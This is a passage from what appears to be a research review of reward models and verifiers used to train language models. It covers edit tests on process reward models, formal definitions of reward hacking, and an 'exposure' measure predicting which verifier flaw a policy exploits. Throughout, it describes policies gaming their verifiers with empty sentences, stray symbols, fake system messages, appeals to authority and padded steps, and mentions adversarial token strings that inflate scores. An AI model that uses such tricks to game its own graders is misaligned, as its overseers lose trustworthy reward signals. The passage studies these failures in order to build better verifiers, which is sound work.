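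Without the question, the Skywork PRM kept most of its small benefit. The Llama model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained, more than a quarter, though Xu and colleagues also call this loss minor. With an unrelated question, the Llama model lost the whole gain.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a text is coherent rather than whether the solution follows from the question. The evidence is mixed. A written solution normally repeats the numbers it uses, so a human grader could also find many mistakes without seeing the question. A good verifier should also react strongly when the numbers in the question change, because the old solution no longer answers the new question. These models do compare the question with the solution when they have both.

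The experiment shows that a solution can earn a good score without any evidence that it answers the right problem. A solution that misreads a condition in its first line and reasons flawlessly from there could therefore also score well, even though its answer is wrong. Experimenters need to test verifiers on solutions like this to find out whether they check correctness or only consistency between steps.

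In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether generative judges notice an error in the reasoning when the final answer is correct. They made several altered copies of 720 solutions with correct answers, in English, Turkish and Portuguese. In one copy of each, they changed a single number in the middle of the solution to a close but wrong value and left the final answer correct. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of these copies, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals.

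Changing the final answer made the two bigger judges reject many more solutions. But they became more lenient again when Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it occurred, so that the reasoning appeared to support the wrong answer. The answer was equally wrong in both versions, so whether the reasoning agreed with it affected the verdict. The changed number in the middle is weaker evidence, because the rest of the solution uses the right value and a judge could notice the change and forgive it as a typo.

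### Eight edits to a solution

Tiwari and colleagues tested PRMs with a wider set of edits before they trained any policies. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, checked that each edit worked as intended, and compared the scores before and after. Four edits changed only the style, and the other four altered the question, removed it, or inserted a false assumption into the reasoning. A good PRM should give the same score after a change of style and a much lower one when the solution is no longer valid.

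| Edit | Qwen PRM, mean change | Skywork PRM, mean change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replace the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
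| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

These means come from a table in the paper's appendix, and they conflict with other parts of the paper on two of the edits. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes a mismatched question, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses it. In the table, however, the Qwen PRM has the larger average drop, so it is unclear which PRM is better at detecting a mismatched question. According to an appendix chart caption, the Qwen PRM misses false assumptions, but its mean change of −0.78 for that edit is among the largest in the table.

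The findings on style don't depend on this conflict. Both PRMs hardly reacted to the four harmless edits, although many reward models for whole responses favor longer answers. Both also missed some of the damage. According to the main text, the Qwen PRM's reactions to false assumptions fell into two groups, with many scores dropping by a full point and many others barely moving. If every score did one or the other, a mean change of −0.78 would imply that about one corrupted solution in five kept its score. In an earlier abstract on these tests, Tiwari and colleagues also report that a substantial fraction of corrupted solutions received unchanged or high scores.

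Tiwari and colleagues call current PRMs "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. If the table is right, that is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose scores changed sharply in response to two of the edits that break a solution. The Skywork PRM's scores may also have changed little in response to false assumptions because it is meant to estimate the chance of success, and the calculation in the paper's example doesn't need the inserted assumption. The scoring rules also affect the results. The Qwen PRM uses the minimum step score, so one suspicious sentence is enough to give the whole solution a low score, while the Skywork PRM uses the last step's score, which can recover after a bad step.

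### Extra steps, new orders and confident words

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) focused on edits that should not change a score. They generated solutions to 1,000 problems, put a plausible error into half of them, and kept 4,687 after filtering. They then added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered independent steps, or inserted words such as "clearly".

For each edit, they measured the correlation between score and correctness (1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation) and the share of scores that rose by more than 10%. Each cell for an edit in the table below gives the fall in correlation, then that share.

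| PRM | Correlation before | Extra steps | New order | Confident words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22% | 0.152; 33% | 0.011; 7% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089; 48% | 0.035; 22% | 0.015; 14% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 12% | 0.115; 30% | 0.020; 10% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093; 39% | 0.049; 15% | 0.010; 8% |

A fifth PRM, from the RLHFlow project, started with a correlation of only 0.10, which had little room to fall. Confident words, perhaps the most obvious shortcut, had the smallest effect on all four PRMs in the table. Extra steps and a new order did more damage, and the PRMs differed in which of the two affected them more.

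Extra steps can work through simple arithmetic. If the score of a solution is the average of its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes it by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps).

If the steps of a doubtful four-step solution average 0.5 and the policy adds four harmless restatements that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.7. If the restatements score lower than the original steps, padding lowers the average. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by only 0.027, yet its correlation with correctness dropped by a third. Uneven score changes can make the ranking of solutions less accurate even when scores don't rise overall.

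This also helps explain why wordiness didn't affect the Qwen PRM's scores in one set of tests, while nearly half its scores rose in the other. Tiwari and colleagues made existing steps wordier and used the lowest step score, which extra material can hardly raise. Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and averaged the step scores, so the average rose whenever the added steps scored better than the rest.

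Some of the score changes after reordering may have been justified, because three annotators who checked a sample of the edited solutions judged the reasoning no longer valid in 11% of the reordered ones. The 10% threshold is also relative, so a rise from 0.010 to 0.012 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.60, though it would matter far less when choosing between solutions.

Shihab and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a judge, and its correlation fell by no more than 0.014 under any edit. This stability alone is not evidence of careful checking, because all three edits preserve the final answer. A judge that read only that answer, or gave every solution the same score, would be perfectly stable. A useful test also needs edits that should change the verdict. The judges in the multilingual study were also stable, even though the edit in that study damaged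 the reasoning.

### From an edit test to a training run

A PRM that ignores rephrasing in these results may still be vulnerable to stylistic tricks once a policy is trained against it. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions of a policy trained on a Skywork PRM, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared.

The discrepancy may come partly from the use of different models. The edit tests used the Skywork PRM with 7 billion parameters, while the policy was trained against the version with 1.5 billion. In another experiment in the same paper, an algorithm searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and these strings affected the smaller model much more. The average score it gave rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the larger model's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35.

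But the same discrepancy could arise with a single model. The edit tests measure the average effect of rewording an ordinary solution. Training samples many wordings and reinforces those that score well, so the policy can benefit from a rare phrase that hardly affects the average. GRPO also enlarges small differences. Suppose four wrong solutions score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14, and the last scores higher only because of its style. That 0.04 difference would look negligible in a table of mean changes, but it determines the whole update here. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the last solution an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only accepted answer gets when the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

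The Qwen PRM also passed the test that searched for token strings to raise its score on flawed solutions. The score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But a policy trained against the PRM reached the maximum reward within 100 steps by writing one empty sentence. Neither the edits nor the token strings tested for this, because they all altered or added to a full solution and never left it out.

Failing an edit test is equally uncertain evidence that a policy will exploit the verifier in training. Three of the eight edits change or remove the question, which a policy can't do during training. It could exploit the same weakness by solving an easier problem than the one set, but it would first have to produce such an answer and get rewarded for it. How often a policy produces an exploit matters, as well as how often the verifier accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the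 pattern a judge accepted most often was the first one exploited in only 6 of 12 runs. Extra steps look like an easier exploit, since a policy can restate a line in any solution, but Shihab and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

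## Which of a verifier's errors does a policy exploit?

Every learned verifier makes mistakes, but policies exploit only some of them. In theory, almost any error makes reward hacking possible, but hacking happens only if the policy writes answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. In the mathematics runs of Huang and colleagues, no policy exploited the original 1.5-billion-parameter judge, although that judge accepted many nonsensical answers.

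### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is a policy's expected reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, however training proceeds.

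Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than a set the owner would prefer, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

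But that proxy is safe only if the robot makes a fixed choice for each room. If it can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days earns an average of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Never cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic on 60% of days earns an average of 0.6 on both.

Language models also sample their outputs at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small variations in action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a single direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ at all, some small change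 to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that already score well on the proxy, because small variations are still possible among them.

By contrast, any finite set of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, as long as the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular verifier is such a proxy.

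A single false positive makes a verifier hackable. Suppose one policy answers correctly 50% of the time and otherwise writes answers that the verifier rejects. Another answers correctly 40% of the time and 30% of the time writes a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The second policy earns a higher proxy reward than the first (0.7 versus 0.5) but a lower true reward (0.4 versus 0.5). False negatives can have the same effect, because a policy may abandon a correct way of answering that the verifier rejects.

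By this definition, even the verifiers that held up in training were hackable. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict", since a verifier counts as hackable if any harmful change to the policy exists, however unlikely training is to find it.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied the path that training takes in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and replace the noisy updates of real training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

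Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). Training on the verifier's reward raises p, but q can move either way. Correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because wrong answers make up a larger share of what the verifier accepts, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more often. For example, if p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward rises by 0.1 but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

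Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two forces. The first, which they call hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favors them more strongly as they become more common. The second, leakage, arises when a parameter change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones makes accepted errors even more likely. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, learning the task eliminates the accepted errors.

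The share of accepted choices that are wrong at the start can therefore determine whether training raises or lowers correctness. In a simulated task where the policy makes a single choice in each situation, correctness rose throughout training when this share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. The reward increased in all three cases.

No one can tell from the rewards alone which of these is happening. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier and starting policy, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training follows the same course and leaves the same records. A monitor that uses only those records will raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors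 without risking losing correct answers.

These are worst-case results. A person who reads a log full of brackets will see that something is wrong, but they are using knowledge about correctness that the rewards don't contain.

Audits can supply such knowledge. Moya and colleagues propose a correction in which someone checks a sample of accepted responses, and the algorithm finds the parameter change that would make the wrong ones less likely. It then removes the part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance keeps rising as before, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

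They tested this on a half-billion-parameter language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that gave those two correctly and the rest incorrectly. After training with ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of the model's responses were accepted by the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

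This was a favorable test because the audits made no mistakes and the shortcut was common from the start. The model's earlier fine-tuning data contained as many accepted errors as correct answers. If the exploit were rarer, a small audit might find no examples to correct.

### Exposure

Gradient theory explains how accepted errors grow, but a real judge has many flaws. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is the number of rewarded examples of a pattern that the starting policy would produce per training step:

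exposure = (responses per step) × (share of responses with the pattern) × (judge's false-positive rate on the pattern).

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, it appeals to an authority instead of solving the problem, and the judge accepts 61% of these appeals. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 accepted responses per step. In another 0.5% of responses, the policy claims to have a proof without giving one, and the judge accepts 90% of these claims, for an exposure of about 1.2. The appeal to authority therefore has the higher exposure, even though the empty proof would look more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone.

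In a run with similar exposures (3.3 and 1.4), the policy began to exploit the appeal to authority by step 60 and never used the empty proof.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, seven judges and 14 types of pattern, including stray symbols, gibberish and text posing as a system message. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a hidden rule-based checker tracked correctness. On its own, the policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates among the patterns so that how often the policy wrote a pattern did not depend on how often the judges accepted it.

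A pattern counted as exploited if the share of test outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and were approved by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | AUROC, 24 core runs | Correct in 12 main runs | Correct in 6 two-pattern runs |
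| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 | 2 |
| How often the policy writes it | 0.847 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.379 | – | – |

The AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen exploited pattern a higher score than an unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy did worse than chance and gave no useful warning of exploitation. This doesn't necessarily mean that accurate judges are more dangerous, because the core runs covered only four judges and each judge has a single accuracy score for all patterns. The false-positive rate alone separated exploited from unexploited patterns nearly as well as exposure did. Exposure's main advantage was in identifying which pattern the policy would exploit first.

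In the main runs, the patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from ordinary training. As a more realistic test, Lyu and colleagues did six runs with only two patterns each, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs, and it also predicted when exploitation would begin, within a wide range.

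The timing is consistent with a policy exploiting a pattern only after that pattern has been rewarded enough times. In the main runs, exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, and the step at which it began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula predicts exploitation at about step 88 for an exposure of 3.1 and at about step 230 for an exposure of 1.2. In the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

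Exposure also helps explain why the more accurate of Huang and colleagues' two judges was exploited more. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate, against 93.3% for the original, but it accepted single stray symbols on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The original could be exploited too, but only when enough of the policy's answers were ones it wrongly accepted.

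These results all come from one small policy and 14 known patterns. Exposure can't be used to predict the exploitation of a pattern that nobody has thought to look for, and a policy trained for longer may find patterns that are very rare at first.

### Why hard problems were the dangerous ones

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems. The starting policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation happened only on the hard problems; on the easy ones, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common.

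GRPO's normalization accounts for much of this difference. If the judge accepts a share r of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − r) / 8r).

An exploit has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only accepted answer in its group, but only 0.5 if it is one of six. (These values are slightly smaller than the GRPO formula given earlier gives, because the trainer uses the sample standard deviation.) Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

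The judge sometimes rejects an exploit, and rejected answers get a negative advantage. A pattern therefore gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The average push on a pattern is roughly proportional to

s × (a − r) / √(r(1 − r)),

where s is the share of responses with the pattern and a is its acceptance rate. With a = 0.61, the push is positive when the judge accepts 20% of all answers and slightly negative when it accepts 64%. This score reached an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because it ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. It also fits the run in which Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition problems that it could hardly ever solve, where exploitation set in within 100 steps.

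The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

### Blocking one pattern

If a judge is known to wrongly accept a pattern, a developer can add a rule that rejects that pattern. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, because it had never relied on the blocked one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy then exploited a different one, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

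Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure imitated a system message, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems. But the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so this pattern had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt, and the policy exploited a different pattern that the judge accepted more often.

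The false-positive rate becomes more important later in a run. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward approaches the judge's acceptance rate for that exploit, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still become more common. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy later switched to the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often. A policy can therefore exploit a common weakness in a verifier first, then a rarer one that works more reliably.

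### Does the verifier rank answers correctly?

Most errors concern answers that are partly right, unlike the plainly worthless patterns in those runs. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure such errors exactly in a task where the policy explained access-control decisions. Each decision depended on ten features of a request, such as the user's role. A program enumerated all 124,416 possible requests and found every minimal set of features that was enough to determine each decision. The true reward combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of a minimal set that the explanation covered).

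They then weakened this exact verifier in several ways and measured two properties of each version before training. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward, so a positive gap means the verifier overrates explanations on average.

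The starting policy had a true reward of 0.731. The table shows the results after 150 training steps, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
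| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

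Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- **Hacked:** The verifiers that ignored irrelevant features taught the policy to pad its explanations with them.
- **Starved:** The verifier that checked only the decision soon accepted every answer. In 137 of 150 steps, all answers in the group got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing.
- **Diluted:** Random misreadings weakened the learning signal without favoring any particular trick.
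- **Harmless:** The last three verifiers in the table often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly.

The most relevant case is the language-model judge, which used Claude Haiku to identify the features that an explanation cited. At the start of training, it scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 on average, well above their true reward of 0.731, and the experimenters informally expected hacking. But adding the same bonus to every answer makes no difference once the algorithm subtracts the group mean. The judge mostly ranked the explanations correctly, and the policy finished level with the two exact-reward runs, which averaged 0.871. This was a single run, and the judge only had to find citations, which is much easier than checking a proof.

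It also shows a weakness of the signed gap, whose sign can depend on which texts one measures. The judge underrated the explanations the experimenters wrote for the audit but overrated the policy's own.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* takes its title from the finding that overrating did 2.3 times as much damage as underrating per unit of selection error, counting only the training steps in which the policy learned anything. The final results differed less. The verifier that checked for sufficiency and the one with 15% misreadings had similar selection errors, and they lowered the policy's true reward by about 0.22 and 0.21. Training reward ended near 1.0 with the sufficiency check but at 0.35 to 0.52 with the misreadings, so a developer would have had more reason to stop the run with misreadings.

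When the experimenters repeated the work with different software and a second model, the sufficiency check reduced the true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, much smaller than before, and they could not explain why. Selection error therefore seems useful for comparing verifiers, but not for predicting how much damage a verifier will do.

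### Errors that work on many questions

A bracket that a judge accepts for any problem is more useful to a policy than a wrong answer accepted for only one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had about 100,000 parameters and learned single-digit multiplication from 64 problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. This kept the false-positive rate constant while they varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

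Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. If training only filtered out rejected answers, that share would stay the same. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%, and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, it rose to 16.0%, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts the answer on only a few problems, the rejections outweigh the rewards. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared the error no longer mattered.

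They also derive an approximate condition for the wrong answer to gain from this sharing. The verifier's acceptance rate for that answer, with each problem weighted by the probability the model gives the answer there, must exceed the verifier's overall acceptance rate. The exact version gives more weight to problems that affect each other strongly. This is close to the condition in the exposure study, where a pattern gained only if the judge accepted it more often than the average answer. In both cases, an exploit must succeed on many questions to earn more reward than the policy's ordinary answers.

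Individual runs varied widely around the average of 16.0%. The ten runs with a fully shared error ended with wrong shares between 2% and 56%, and five of them finished below the starting value. Sampled GRPO produced a much larger average increase of 66 percentage points. Hacking depended on sharing at every learning rate at which training was stable, but whether it rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate.

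Li and colleagues also compared two ways to repair a verifier. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors that were specific to single problems. Accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair was better. At the lower learning rate, however, most of the gap also appeared in a model without shared parameters, so parameter sharing can't be its main cause there.

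### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

Some experiments suggest that a verifier can be wrong quite often without much harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and randomly reversed some of the test results. Their main experiment reversed every result in a group of answers at once, with a fixed probability. Up to a probability of 20%, the policy's score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of its score when trained on unaltered results. At 30%, it was about two points lower.

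The mathematics explains why. Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is

(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A.

When the false-positive and false-negative rates both equal e, the factor J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate) is 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3, the policy still gets 40% of the original signal, in the right direction.

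This result may not generalize. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors also seemed to do more harm when they affected answers individually rather than in groups. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 when reversals affected individual answers and 0.891 when they affected whole groups, compared with 0.900 for clean training, though only two runs used individual reversals.

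Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a policy couldn't learn to exploit any particular error. But a learned verifier tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer.

A verifier's false-positive rate is an average over a set of wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the errors are random or concentrated in one type of answer. It can also change when training changes the answers the policy writes. Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of a policy's wrong answers before training. One accepts them at random, while the other accepts every wrong answer of one type and no others. If the policy learns to write only that type, the first verifier's false-positive rate stays at 10% and the second's rises to 100%.

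In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by building specific error patterns into a verifier for a simple task. Depending on the pattern, the policy learned more slowly, stopped improving too early or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. Because they chose the patterns by hand, the experiment doesn't show how often learned verifiers make the harmful kind of error.

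Plesner and colleagues have a likely example in their own experiments. They also trained policies on the verdicts of two language models, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge accepted more wrong results than the larger one did. These were single runs, and the policy trained on the smaller judge still finished above its starting score of 0.487.

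The two positions are compatible. A noisy verifier can still be good enough if its errors are unpredictable, but the experiments with random noise provide little evidence about a judge whose errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

### What verifier training has to change

In the formula for the average push on a pattern, better verifier training can lower a, the pattern's acceptance rate, but it has no direct effect on s, how often the policy writes the pattern. If s is close to zero, lowering a will improve the verifier's score on a benchmark that contains the pattern but will have almost no effect on the policy at that stage of training.

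The verifier doesn't have to reject every example of a pattern that the policy does write. A modest improvement may be enough to stop the policy from exploiting it. The appeal to authority in the earlier example made up 2% of responses and had an acceptance rate of 61%. Verifier training would have to cut that rate to about 37% to bring the pattern's exposure below 1.92, the lowest value at which exploitation occurred in the main runs. Below roughly 21%, the judge's average acceptance rate in those two-pattern runs, GRPO would start to discourage the pattern. The exact thresholds are specific to that experiment.

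Making a verifier stricter could worsen exploitation. Suppose the verifier still accepts an exploit 60% of the time but now rejects many correct answers, so that its overall acceptance rate falls from 40% to 20%. For the same s, the push on the exploit rises from 0.41 to 1.0 because fewer correct answers earn reward. Verifier training therefore has to lower false positives without adding many false negatives.

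It also has to cover more than the most obvious weakness. In the blocked-pattern runs, removing the weakness a policy had exploited delayed exploitation by no more than 20 steps, and in other runs, patterns with low exposure at the start later took over. False positives matter only if the policy can reach the outputs that trigger them during training, and they matter most when those outputs work on many questions.

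A direct way to look for errors that a policy could exploit is to sample answers from the policy, score them with the verifier and have someone independently check the accepted ones. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples per set of problems, about 5% of the responses in one of their training runs, to estimate how often a policy wrote each pattern. Repeating the check during training would also catch patterns that the starting policy rarely wrote.

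Counterfactual training usually starts from deliberately corrupted solutions instead of the policy's own outputs. It can reduce false positives on those outputs only to the extent that what the verifier learns also applies to the policy's mistakes.

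## How are verifiers trained on counterfactual reasoning steps, and how have they been tested?

Counterfactual training of verifiers comes from research on classifying text, and its main weakness came to light there too.

### Rewritten film reviews

A classifier trained on film reviews can learn that the word "horror" signals a negative review, although a film's genre doesn't determine the verdict. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite reviews so that the verdict reversed. The writers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One of them changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. Genre words usually stay in both versions, so they appear about equally often in positive and negative reviews and stop predicting the verdict.

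A linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews correctly classified 85% of new originals but only 54% of rewritten ones, close to chance. When rewrites made up half of its training data, it scored 84% on originals and 87% on rewrites. BERT, an early language model, improved less on the rewrites, from 86% to 95%.

BERT could also tell rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time. This did little harm because people had rewritten both positive and negative reviews, so signs of rewriting didn't predict the label. The risk is greater if every wrong solution in a verifier's training data is an edited copy of a correct one, because the verifier could learn to detect traces of editing instead of errors in reasoning.

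Results were weaker in natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on rewritten examples helped no more than training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less reliable on difficult cases.

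Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered the explanation that a model trained on edited pairs cannot distinguish a genuine reason that nobody edited from a shortcut. For example, if a sentence says that two children are eating, and every edit contradicts it by changing the verb to "drinking", a model trained on these pairs learns to compare verbs. Nothing in the pairs trains it to compare numbers, because "two" appears in both halves of each pair, so it may miss the contradiction when a new sentence mentions three children.

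They proved a version of this for a linear model. Let e be the share of the genuine signal that the edits change, and suppose a shortcut is as strong as the whole genuine signal. Training on the edited pairs then gives a larger error than training on ordinary data if

e < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77.

In this model, edits that cover only half of the genuine signal do more harm than good.

Real classifiers showed the same weakness. One trained on pairs that differed by inserted words scored 79% on new pairs of that kind but 55% on pairs that differed by a negation. A classifier trained on ordinary data scored 75% and 69%, respectively. Accuracy on a different dataset improved when Joshi and He used more kinds of edits with the same number of examples.

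The edits also strengthened a shortcut in the original data, where sentences with words such as "not" were more likely to be contradictions. On sentences that contained such a word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 56% after counterfactual training and 63% after ordinary training.

### From a valid argument to a corrupted one

A reasoning step is valid if it follows from what came before, and in formal logic a program can check this. Chi and Wang used such a program to build the training pairs in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*.

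To build each example, researchers start with a conclusion and work backwards, using rule templates to find facts that would establish it. A symbolic prover checks every step to ensure that the chain from the given facts to the conclusion is valid. The researchers then choose a step k and replace it with an error that fits the rule used there. They use the prover to check whether the false step follows from the earlier steps, and discard the example if it does. Otherwise, the prover recomputes all later steps as if the false step were true.

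For example, suppose the north gate of a park is open and four rules hold:

1. Exactly one of the north gate and the south gate is open.
2. Exactly one of the south gate and the café is open.
3. The cook is at work exactly when the café is open.
4. Exactly one of the cook and the gardener is at work.

The question is whether the gardener is at work. Here is a pair of chains with an error at step 2:

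| Step | Correct chain | Corrupted chain | Label in corrupted chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The south gate is closed. | The south gate is closed. | Valid |
| 2 | So the café is open. | So the café is closed. | Invalid |
| 3 | So the cook is at work. | So the cook is not at work. | Invalid |
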